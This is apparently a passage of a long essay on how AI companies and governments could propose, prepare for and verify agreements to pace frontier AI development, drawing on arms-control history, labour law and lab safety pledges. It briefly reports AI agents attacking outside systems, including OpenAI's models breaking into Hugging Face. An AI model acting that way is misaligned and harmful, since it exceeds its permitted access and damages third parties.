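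The mechanism is believable, because losing good researchers over its conduct harms a laboratory. It could also apply to a refused proposal. If candidates told Dogwood that they had chosen Alder because Alder offered to wait and Dogwood refused, the refusal would start to hurt Dogwood's recruiting. But Amodei is describing the success of his own strategy and names no rival or practice, and a company can become "more interested" in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, worries that candidates may cite the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the other companies a false idea of how much it matters to recruits. That would be another case of Kuran's preference falsification, this time in favour of safety.

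Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic's example encourages racing as well as restraint, since by racing to superintelligence it leads others to race too. A rival trying to predict Anthropic's next move can consider both, and may well give more weight to the racing.

In the clearest case of one laboratory following another, OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators after Anthropic had done so in September. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading American AI companies signed later that month, advocated similar steps for the whole industry. OpenAI had its own reasons to accept evaluators after its agents' attacks in the summer, so Anthropic's example may not have been decisive. According to Mowshowitz, neither company is giving evaluators everything it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

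Anthropic's commitment was also unconditional, which made it more informative than a promise that depends on competitors, and OpenAI could match it without negotiating. Hassabis's statement was conditional on everybody taking part, so no single rival could have met the condition. Transformer reported no change of plan by a competitor, but its report came out the same week, when it was too soon to tell. The calls for limits that Amodei, Altman and Brockman published on 30 November are not much better evidence of influence, since both companies had been through the same alarming summer and might have reached similar views separately.

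Those two calls create a new problem that more trust alone would not solve. Farrell and Rabin describe two people who want to spend the evening together but announce different plans, one for the opera and the other for a prize fight. Each announcement is believable, but the pair are no better coordinated than before. Amodei wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days and capability levels set by an agency, while Altman and Brockman want limits measured partly by perplexity. Each company could now believe that the other sincerely wants a limit and still not know which limit to prepare for.

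## Preparing for an agreement that cannot yet be made

Readiness means having the drafts, verification methods, channels and trained people that let parties make an agreement quickly once they are willing. Choosing a limit to prepare for is one part of it. The argument for readiness is that parties can become willing much faster than they can develop any of these things. Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times in May that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the AI dialogue with China, and that they had not seemed very interested. After Mythos appeared, he said, this had "all changed in the past few weeks". Designing and testing a way to inspect another country's data centres would take longer than that.

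Suppose a good inspection method takes two years to develop, and a scare makes both governments willing to sign an agreement, but only for six months. If they start work on the day of the scare, the method will be ready 18 months too late. During those six months, they can only sign an agreement that neither can check, or sign nothing.

### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon described this problem in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on 247 interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. He thought three processes run largely independently. Officials come to see some conditions as problems, specialists work out proposals, and the politics shifts with elections and the public mood. A "policy window" opens when a change in the problems or the politics makes officials receptive. Somebody then has to attach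 a worked-out proposal to the problem before the window closes. It may close because the crisis fades, the officials change jobs, or nobody has a proposal to offer.

In Kingdon's account, most proposals exist before the problems they end up solving. Advocates of federal money for urban mass transit presented it as a cure for congestion, then for pollution, then for the energy shortage. They also spent years getting other specialists used to the idea, a process Kingdon called "softening up".

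Kingdon's evidence comes from one country's domestic politics, but an agreement between rivals needs a policy window to be open in both countries at once. If each government were willing in one year out of ten, and the years were unrelated, both would be willing in only one year out of a hundred. The windows are most likely to coincide after a shock that frightens both governments. Windows are also easier to identify after somebody has used them than to predict, so Kingdon's account gives a reason to prepare without indicating when an agreement might become possible.

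### The seismologists who started eighteen years early

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to discuss how to detect nuclear tests. They agreed that an underground explosion deep enough to contain its radioactive debris could be recognised only by its seismic waves, which resemble those of an earthquake. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) reports that the British delegation proposed 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land, each with about ten sensors. These would have identified 90% of earthquakes as large as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have had to investigate the rest, which the Soviet experts estimated at 20 events a year and the Americans at 100.

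Nobody built the network. The Cuban Missile Crisis made both governments more willing to limit testing, but they still could not agree on inspections. The Americans wanted at least seven a year on Soviet soil, and Khrushchev would accept no more than three. The treaty of 1963 therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, and the nuclear powers carried out well over a thousand more underground tests. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor about as well as Washington had required in 1963, but the two governments had turned to other things. The opportunity seems to have passed before monitoring was good enough, though weapons designers and many senators also opposed a complete ban for reasons other than verification.

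After another inconclusive meeting of experts in 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, decided that occasional meetings would never produce anything and that they wanted a permanent group with a mandate from governments. Sweden proposed one to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1976), the negotiating body in Geneva, which set up the Group of Scientific Experts that July. The Soviet Union sent nobody to the first session, but Soviet seismologists soon joined, and a Chinese expert was attending by 1986.

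The group's job was to specify a monitoring system, not to negotiate a ban. It designed a two-level exchange of data. Each station would routinely report a few measurements of every signal, such as arrival time and amplitude, and send the full recording only when another country asked about a particular event. At first the measurements went by telex over the lines that weather services used.

The group then tested the system on natural earthquakes, which provided plenty of practice without nuclear explosions. The first global test, in 1984, used only the short reports, and the second, in 1991, added full recordings. Experimental centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the results. *GSETT 3* (1994) describes plans for a third, operationally realistic test, which began in January 1995 and ran for five years.

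American, British and Soviet diplomats negotiated on a full test ban from 1977 to 1980 without finishing, and in 1982 the Reagan administration decided not to resume the talks, but the seismologists kept working. After the Cold War, Moscow and Washington both suspended testing, and in 1994 the Geneva conference opened negotiations on a complete ban. In the mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, the conference directed its negotiators to take the seismologists' work into account. The negotiators finished in less than three years. The treaty's network of 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations is close to the 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations that the seismologists had planned for their third test.

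Rivals can develop verification together for years while their leaders refuse to negotiate, and negotiators may later use the results, as they did with the Group of Scientific Experts' work on detecting nuclear tests. It is unclear how much difference the group made. Without it, the negotiators might have needed a few more years, and the political opportunity might have passed by then. The group also had advantages that most preparations lack, including official status, long mandates and governments that at least claimed to want a ban. Its work could not make any country ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and it is still not in force because it needs ratification by nine more countries, including the United States, China and Russia, which has withdrawn its ratification. The treaty's monitoring network operates anyway, and it detected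 all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

### Open Skies

At another Geneva summit, on 21 July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and allow each other to take photographs from the air. Khrushchev told him the same day that he regarded this as spying. Eisenhower reportedly said years later that he had been sure the Soviets would refuse. The United States then photographed the Soviet Union secretly, using U-2 spy planes from 1956 and satellites from 1960.

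President George H. W. Bush revived the proposal in May 1989 and extended it to each side's allies. The following January a Canadian aircraft made a trial flight over Hungary. Formal talks began a month later, then stalled, partly because Soviet negotiators wanted to keep some areas closed. They made progress again after the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, and the parties signed the Treaty on Open Skies in March 1992. It took effect in 2002, and its members flew more than 1,500 missions over one another's territory.

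Both powers Eisenhower designed the treaty for have since left it. The United States left in November 2020, accusing Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Russia denied breaking the treaty and left in December 2021. The remaining members, most of them European, can still fly over one another's territory.

Open Skies shows that a refused proposal can be revived, even when the person who made it expected the refusal. It is a poorer example of preparation, because hardly anyone seems to have worked on the scheme for most of the 34 years between Eisenhower's speech and Bush's. Bush's officials inherited the idea and its name, but diplomats still needed almost three years to settle the details. By then Washington and Moscow could see by satellite much of what the flights would show, so the treaty mattered most to members without satellites. An AI agreement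 that took almost three years to negotiate would come too late to help anyone who shares Amodei's fears about the next year.

We know about both efforts because a treaty followed. Governments that wanted to verify the ban on biological weapons had experts study possible methods in 1992 and 1993, then negotiated a draft protocol from 1995 to 2001. The United States rejected it, and the ban still has no inspectors. Few people outside the field remember that work, and even specialists have presumably forgotten other efforts. The seismologists' success therefore shows that preparing can succeed, but not how often it does.

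### What the signatories of Pacing the Frontier want

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon speed up its own development beyond anyone's ability to control it, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they wanted to be able to do so later, and asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

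The number of signatures grew from 1,134 on the first day to 1,324 in the programmer Simon Willison's count. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reprints an early tally that gives a better idea of how widespread the support was.

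| Company | Signatories | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The staff numbers come from LinkedIn, so the shares are rough. Senior staff signed at a much higher rate than the rest, and Elon Musk's AI company was largely absent. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

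The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes two critics of the request. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves, but the signatories did not request a slowdown by one side. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote of the companies' leaders, "They could just stop." That criticism applies more to the chief executives who signed than to the engineers, who cannot stop a company by themselves. Other critics suspected large companies of wanting rules that would keep out smaller ones.

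Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), complained that the letter was too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapse, somebody would close it immediately. Mowshowitz thought the mildness was deliberate and correct, because people could sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was or whether it was time to act. Asking for readiness has that advantage, but it also makes a signature weak evidence of what the signatory would accept once the tools exist.

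In a September statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to immediately establish a mutually agreed framework for pacing. The companies would then move from preparing for an agreement to making one among themselves, without waiting for the federal government.

### What inspectors could check

The tools that the signatories want do not exist yet, but researchers have a fair idea of what some would look like. Most involve chips, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them and few companies can make them. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme with three parts. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, the developer would keep enough records to prove how it had produced each snapshot, and governments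 would track the chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly assemble a large supply.

Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a fraction *f* of the chips took part in a forbidden training run and inspectors checked *n* chips at random, the chance of catching at least one would be about

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Suppose a country has a million chips and uses 10,000 of them to cheat, so *f* is 1%. Checking 300 chips would give a 95% chance of detection. If the country cheated with only 1,000 chips, 300 checks would catch it 26% of the time, though a training run on so few chips would also be much slower. The formula doesn't cover chips that inspectors don't know exist, and it holds only if nobody can tamper with the snapshots.

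In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, identified six largely independent approaches to verification. These include security features built into chips, separate devices that monitor chips from outside, and methods that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. Using several at once would make evasion harder. They concluded that states could eventually verify an agreement this way, but only after solving some hard engineering problems. Inspectors would also have to detect cheating without learning trade or military secrets.

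A limit on AI systems that build their successors would be harder to check than a limit on large training runs. The same chips can switch from answering customers' questions to running automated research within a day, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were. Little of this verification is ready for governments to rely on. In September, top American officials doubted that anyone could verify or enforce an AI agreement with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026).

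In November 2025 MIRI's technical governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 probably needed in 2023, and prohibit some kinds of research. The team thought the agreement would prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it immediately, but acknowledged that governments had no political will to do so.

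A draft of this kind goes out of date. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take less than 10²⁴ in just over two years, and a limit of 10²⁴ will no longer stop it. MIRI's draft is also a plan for a halt, so people who want only to pace development would have to rewrite much of it. Still, a negotiator who disliked half of its articles would do better to cross them out than to write a new draft from scratch.

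Readiness depends on people as well as documents. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019, and that these helped prepare for the official meeting in Geneva in 2024. By American accounts that meeting went poorly, so the talks had led to little agreement, but they did leave some people in each country who knew whom to call.

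### Pauses with a trigger

Governments and companies could also agree now on a pause that would begin only if a stated danger appeared. Such a conditional pause might apply once a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running there without help, and last until its developer showed that it could prevent this. (Alder's offer had a different condition, which was that its rivals did the same.)

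People who disagree about the danger can accept the same agreement to pause if a trigger is met. Suppose a pause would cost a company $10 billion. An executive who sees a 5% chance of the trigger being met in the next two years expects to lose $500 million. One who thinks the chance is 60% expects to lose $6 billion, but she also thinks the pause will probably be needed. Nobody has to give up anything on the day of signing, and safety researchers would have more capable models to study during the pause than if it began now.

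However, someone has to decide whether the condition has been met. In its own policy, OpenAI promised to pause development if risk reached a "critical" level, until it had better controls. After its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, several outside experts told Fortune that the incident may have met that threshold. When Nolan reported on the letter in late July, OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. A company that judges its own models will be tempted to find that the latest one falls just short of the trigger. Rivals who shared a trigger would therefore need to choose a common test and an outside evaluator before either had a model to protect.

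A trigger might also come too late if a model first showed a dangerous ability by using it. The sensible remedy is to set the trigger well below the level of ability anyone fears, though that makes the pause more likely and so harder to win agreement for.

### An AI Chernobyl

Jeremie and Edouard Harris make the starkest case for hurrying. They expect a disaster, which they call an "AI Chernobyl", to send Trump straight to Xi, and they told Shapira that the United States should have its enforcement tools ready by then. Otherwise the two leaders could suddenly become willing to agree while engineers still needed years to finish the tools.

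The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and by 26 September governments had adopted two conventions, one on giving other countries early warning of a nuclear accident and one on helping countries deal with one. Experts drafted both in about four weeks that summer. They could work so fast because the International Atomic Energy Agency had issued guidelines on the same subjects in 1984 and 1985, when governments were unwilling to make them binding.

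That is an unusually clear example of readiness. But the two conventions required little of anyone, and neither limited what kind of reactor a country could build. A convention on the safety of reactors themselves followed only in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports. So the Harris brothers may be right that a disaster would bring a quick deal but wrong about what the deal would contain. If preparation stops at hotlines and incident reports, leaders will probably sign an agreement that covers only those.

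A deal made in a panic can also go too far. Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which included surveillance powers that the Justice Department had wanted before the attacks. Kingdon's theory predicts this, since officials in a hurry reach for whatever proposal is available, which may have been written for another purpose. Anyone who fears that a frightened government would impose a permanent ban or take control of the laboratories has good reason to prepare a better proposal. Several competing drafts, published while people are calm enough to criticise them, would be safer than one. An expiry date would also help, because governments could then correct a mistake without having to agree that they had made one.

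### Work that may never be used

Suppose no window opens. The work may then be wasted, but a small chance of using it can still justify a good deal of effort. Return to the invented agreement that cuts the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. If there is a 5% chance that both governments become willing in time, and preparation would then raise the chance of a sound agreement by 40 points, preparing cuts the risk by

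0.05 × 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 4 in 10,000.

That is four times the gain from the proposal in the earlier example. If the chance of a window is 1% instead, the gain falls to 0.8 in 10,000. Nobody knows the real figures, but preparation has other uses that don't depend on Beijing. Both the waiting period that Amodei wants in American law and a voluntary pact between Anthropic and OpenAI would need some way to check that companies had complied.

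Hawks have a different objection, that preparation might lead to an agreement. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talking to Beijing but warns that talks can drift towards enforceable limits, and notes that the Washington Naval Treaty also began with talks. That risk is a reason to be careful about what one signs, but a poor reason to remain unable to inspect. Dodge and Hochberg oppose an agreement largely because they expect China to cheat, and a government that could detect cheating would be better able to refuse a bad deal and to make a good one.

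People who want restraint raise the more awkward objection, which is that a company can fund research on verification for years and attend every workshop without ever telling a rival what it would accept. There is always another technical problem to solve, so the company never has to say that the work is finished. Sinofsky's remark is unfair to most of the people who signed in July, but it would be fair to an executive who signed, endorsed the research and then treated it as a substitute for making an offer.

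Preparing without consulting the rival is also likely to go wrong. A company may build a device for monitoring chips and then learn that its rival will never allow foreign hardware in its data centres, or that the rival's real concern is being frozen in second place. The seismologists avoided this problem because Soviet scientists helped to design the system and ran one of its data centres. The best-known signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* all work for American-owned companies. If they want tools that Chinese laboratories would trust, someone has to invite Chinese engineers to help. That invitation is a small proposal, which Beijing or Washington could refuse.

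### Two duties instead of one

If an agreement is unattainable for now, a party that has already made a serious attempt has, roughly, a duty to prepare for one rather than to keep proposing it. Once Alder's rivals have refused both its revised terms and its smaller proposals, asking again achieves little until something changes. Alder can still help bring about that change. If Dogwood refused because nobody could detect cheating, Alder has reason to help develop inspections.

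The reasons to prepare for an agreement are the same as the reasons to propose one. A company that adds to the danger, or could help to remove it only by acting with others, should not leave the others unable to act once they are willing. Dean Ball, who runs OpenAI's work on strategic futures and signed the letter, said that he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for it would be "negligent". He is surely right about any company whose leaders say they may need to slow down one day. How much an organization should do depends on what it can contribute. A leading laboratory can let outside engineers try to verify its training runs, which no university can offer. A government can pay for the research and appoint people who will be in place to use it.

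When agreement is not yet possible, a party that has not proposed restraint still has a duty to propose it, and also a duty to prepare for it. The lack of a reliable inspection method does not excuse an American company from telling its rivals what it would accept once one exists. The company could make that offer now, on the condition that such a method is developed. Its engineers would then know what to build, and its rivals would know what the company would do if the engineers succeeded.

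## When a proposal is only cover

A proposal may serve only as cover, protecting the proposer's reputation or freedom of action while changing nothing. If a company's offer of restraint depends on an inspection method nobody has developed, for example, no rival can accept it yet, so the company could safely repeat it for years without losing any training time.

Suppose Alder does not intend to slow down, and a legislature is considering a law that would make the 60-day wait compulsory for every company in the country. Alder sends its rivals a public letter offering the same wait, on terms it knows Dogwood will reject. Newspapers praise Alder as responsible, and when Dogwood refuses, people blame Dogwood for the race. Alder's lobbyists then use the offer to improve its chance of avoiding the law, telling legislators that a law would be premature while the industry is still looking for a voluntary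 arrangement.

Alder's offer probably does the most harm by making the 60-day law less likely to pass. In the earlier invented example, a proposal cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. Suppose the law would cut it by 1 percentage point. If the offer makes the law 1 percentage point less likely to pass, the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which cancels the gain. If it makes the law 10 points less likely to pass, the loss is ten times the gain.

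### What voluntary action does to support for regulation

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether companies can avoid strict government rules by adopting mild ones of their own. They ran experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials, the groups whose demands usually lead to environmental regulation. Relatively modest voluntary programmes by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules.

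This worked even on activists, which is a little surprising because they have more reason than most people to be suspicious. According to Malhotra (Stanford GSB, 2019), the companies are trying to convey that they are dealing with the problem themselves, so burdensome rules are unnecessary.

The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined the programme. A refused proposal is one that at least one rival did not join, so on this evidence a single company's rejected offer should provide weaker cover than a mild agreement that all the large companies sign. The companies in the experiments were also doing something modest for the environment, while a refused offer does nothing about AI. But a refusal gives the proposer someone to blame, which a voluntary programme does not, and the experiments did not test what difference that makes.

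Heading off a law isn't always bad. David Dana and Janice Nadler point out in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) that self-regulation can be cheaper than government rules, though the benefits may be smaller and depend on companies making a genuine effort. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), by Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad, presents a mathematical model of companies, activists and a regulator. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. A delay of a year or two may be tolerable in a dispute about packaging, but it would be much worse if Amodei is right about how close the danger is.

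Making a proposal might also change how the proposer behaves afterwards. People who have done something good feel freer to do something less good, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. In a 2001 experiment by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller, participants were more willing to favour a man for a stereotypically male job after having the chance to reject blatantly sexist statements. By analogy, an executive who has publicly called for restraint might feel more comfortable ordering the next training run.

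Later research has made the effect look smaller. In 2015, Irene Blanken and colleagues pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. At that size, a random person who had first done something good would behave worse than a random person who hadn't about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. In 2019, Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. One method gave an effect of 0.18 and another gave −0.05, which is practically nothing.

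The most useful result for AI comes from Amanda Rotella and colleagues (2025), who analysed 111 experiments with 19,335 participants. The licensing effect was 0.61 when somebody had watched the good deed and 0.14 when nobody had. They concluded that licensing is mostly about reputation rather than self-image. If that carries over from students to chief executives, which is a big step, carelessness is more likely to follow public proposals than private letters.

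### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. That month Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Truman, presented a plan for international control to a new United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mines onwards. Once the system was running, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

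Most of the Baruch Plan came from a report that Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had overseen a few months earlier. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with countries banning atomic weapons and destroying their stocks before working out controls. In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

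Stalin had obvious reasons to refuse. He would have had to open his country to inspectors, give up his bomb programme while the Americans kept their bombs until the last stage, and trust an organisation in which the United States could usually count on a majority. Historians disagree about whether Washington wanted him to refuse. Larry Gerber has argued that Baruch's plan was an attempt to use the American monopoly to secure a world order on American terms. Barton Bernstein thought neither government was ready to take the risks the other required. David Holloway, who studied the Soviet side, doubts that Stalin would have accepted even the milder Acheson–Lilienthal version, because he was determined to have a bomb.

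Truman told Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure that nobody else could arm. Someone who wanted a refusal might have written that, but so might someone who wanted an agreement and feared being cheated. When a proposer has an honest reason for terms that the other side can hardly accept, those terms are weak evidence of bad faith, though they do show that the proposer hasn't tried very hard to reach an agreement.

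### The zero option

By 1981 the Soviet Union had deployed hundreds of SS-20 missiles, which could reach any capital in western Europe. In response, NATO planned to station 572 American missiles there from 1983. In October 1981, at least a quarter of a million people marched in Bonn against nuclear weapons. On 18 November President Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and two older types of missile. This offer was known as the zero option.

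The idea had earlier supporters on the West German left, but its main advocate in Washington was Richard Perle, a Pentagon official known for distrusting arms control. Many observers concluded that he had chosen it because Moscow would refuse. Reagan's secretary of state, Alexander Haig, thought it absurd to expect the Soviets to scrap missiles they had already paid for in exchange for missiles the Americans had not yet deployed. The offer also gave NATO governments cover, because it reassured anxious Europeans and let those governments blame Moscow's refusal for the missiles that followed.

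During a walk in the woods near Geneva in July 1982, the two negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, sketched a compromise that would have left each side some missiles in Europe. Both governments rejected it. The American missiles began to arrive in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out.

Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and, over the next two years, moved towards the American position. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed a treaty to eliminate, under inspection, all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it.

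Perle may have wanted a refusal, but he helped to write one of the most successful disarmament proposals of the century. A proposal can evidently do good even if some of the people behind it want it to fail. One reason is that several people shape a government's proposal. Reagan seems to have meant the offer, whatever some of his officials hoped. Another is that the terms were simple and public, so Gorbachev could accept more or less what was on paper, and an American president could not easily reject his own offer. Some Western leaders were alarmed when Gorbachev accepted, but by then it was awkward to object.

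The case does not justify insincere proposals. Agreement took six years, a new Soviet leader and a deployment that frightened both sides, and a government that had wanted an agreement in 1982 might have got a partial one from the walk in the woods. But the case shows that suspicion about the proposer is a poor reason to ignore an offer. If Dogwood thinks Alder is bluffing, it can accept the offer or name the changes that would let it accept, and a bluffing Alder would then have to keep its word or break it in public.

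### Surface bargaining

Motives are hard to prove, and labour lawyers have had to judge those of bargainers without direct evidence. American law requires employers and unions to meet and bargain in good faith, but it doesn't require either side to agree or make a concession. This leaves room for *surface bargaining*, in which an employer attends the meetings and talks politely but makes sure they produce no agreement.

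The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the law, looks at all of a party's conduct. In a 1984 case about an Atlanta hotel, it listed warning signs: delaying tactics, unreasonable demands, changing working conditions without consulting the union, going around the union to its members, sending negotiators who lack authority to agree, withdrawing terms already agreed, and scheduling meetings arbitrarily. None is conclusive, and an employer can bargain hard without breaking the law.

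In 1960, General Electric bargained with its unions using a method named after its vice-president Lemuel Boulware. The company worked out what it considered a fair offer, advertised it heavily to its workers and then held to it almost without change. The National Labor Relations Board found that this was bad faith, and a federal appeals court upheld the finding in 1969. The problem was the combination of a nearly fixed offer and a publicity campaign that bypassed the negotiators. A company that publishes a proposal for AI restraint but never discusses it with its rivals is doing something similar.

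Five questions adapt this approach to proposals of AI restraint:

1. Could the other side accept the terms without giving up something it is bound to protect?
2. Did the proposer send the offer to somebody able to accept it?
3. Would the proposer perform if the answer were yes?
4. Does the proposer's lobbying agree with the offer?
5. Did the proposer revise the offer after a refusal, in response to the reasons given?

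Except for the one about lobbying, these questions resemble the tests international courts apply to states with a duty to negotiate. The lobbying question matters more for companies, because the law they are trying to influence may be the main alternative to the agreement they propose. A sincere proposer can still do badly on one of the questions. Baruch's plan does badly on the question about acceptable terms even if he was sincere, and the zero option did badly on the question about revision in 1982.

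The November proposals get mixed results on the first two questions. Amodei's went to legislators, who can at least enact it, but Altman and Brockman's contains no number for a rival to accept. Still, OpenAI has released data on the perplexity of its own models over time, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called "an excellent sign". Such data would help rivals discuss where to set a limit, so a company that only wanted applause would be less likely to publish them. It is too early to ask about revision because neither proposal has received a formal answer.

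### Promises that changed before they applied

A company's record of keeping promises is the best available evidence of whether it would keep a conditional one. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

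Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made little sense to bind the company alone while competitors raced ahead. That is a respectable argument, and Alexander objects to stopping alone for much the same reason. Giving up a promise openly is also better than keeping one on paper that the company would break. But Kaplan's argument supports a promise to pause *if competitors do*, and Anthropic could have replaced the old pledge with that offer. Instead, it tied the pause to the size of its own lead, which gives rivals no reason to slow down, since they would only fall further behind.

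In November, Amodei promised to stop if Anthropic ever no longer believed it could build AI safely. This restores something like the old pledge, but more vaguely. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, could find no explanation of why Amodei expects to recognise such a situation and then stop. The 14-day wait and the delay to Anthropic's next model are better evidence than the promise, because they have already slowed the company.

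Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes an earlier change. It reports that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth level of safety precautions before it reached the third, but released Claude 4 Opus in May 2025 under third-level precautions without the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had superseded the old policy and that its current policy does set thresholds for the fourth level. A marked-up document on Anthropic's website discussed the change, but the company's main summary of revisions did not.

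OpenAI has done much the same. It used to say that it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk, but it abandoned that limit in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Some safety experts praised the new framework for defining risk categories more clearly and covering models that might replicate themselves. In OpenAI's favour, it did suspend work on its most capable models this September.

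Both companies have reason to revise rules they wrote before they understood the technology. But both have loosened a promise at about the time it would have begun to restrict them. A rival considering an offer from either would be sensible to ask for a penalty, or at least a notice period, so that the company could not rewrite the terms the week before they applied.

### Employee-like access in practice

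The promise to admit embedded evaluators was unilateral, so no one else's refusal can excuse falling short of it. Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Yet as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to competitors.

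Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports and only redacted confidential information.

Later in October, Anthropic gave access to six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, on terms described in Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own, considerably different arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

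| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Internal systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can see | Selected models, data and records, depending on the assessment |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No access to Slack, the internal messaging system; OpenAI approves which staff assessors may talk to |
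| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings on risks, incidents or practices; METR can publicly challenge redactions | Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, with redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

Anthropic's terms for METR come fairly close to its promise, but its terms for other evaluators fall further short. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has opposed such commercial ties in an open letter.

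OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of Altman's pledge. Apollo will have six people there for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. METR will study misbehaviour in a single large training run, which OpenAI acknowledged was narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers an evaluator's main job. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI dictates different terms to each assessor. (Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

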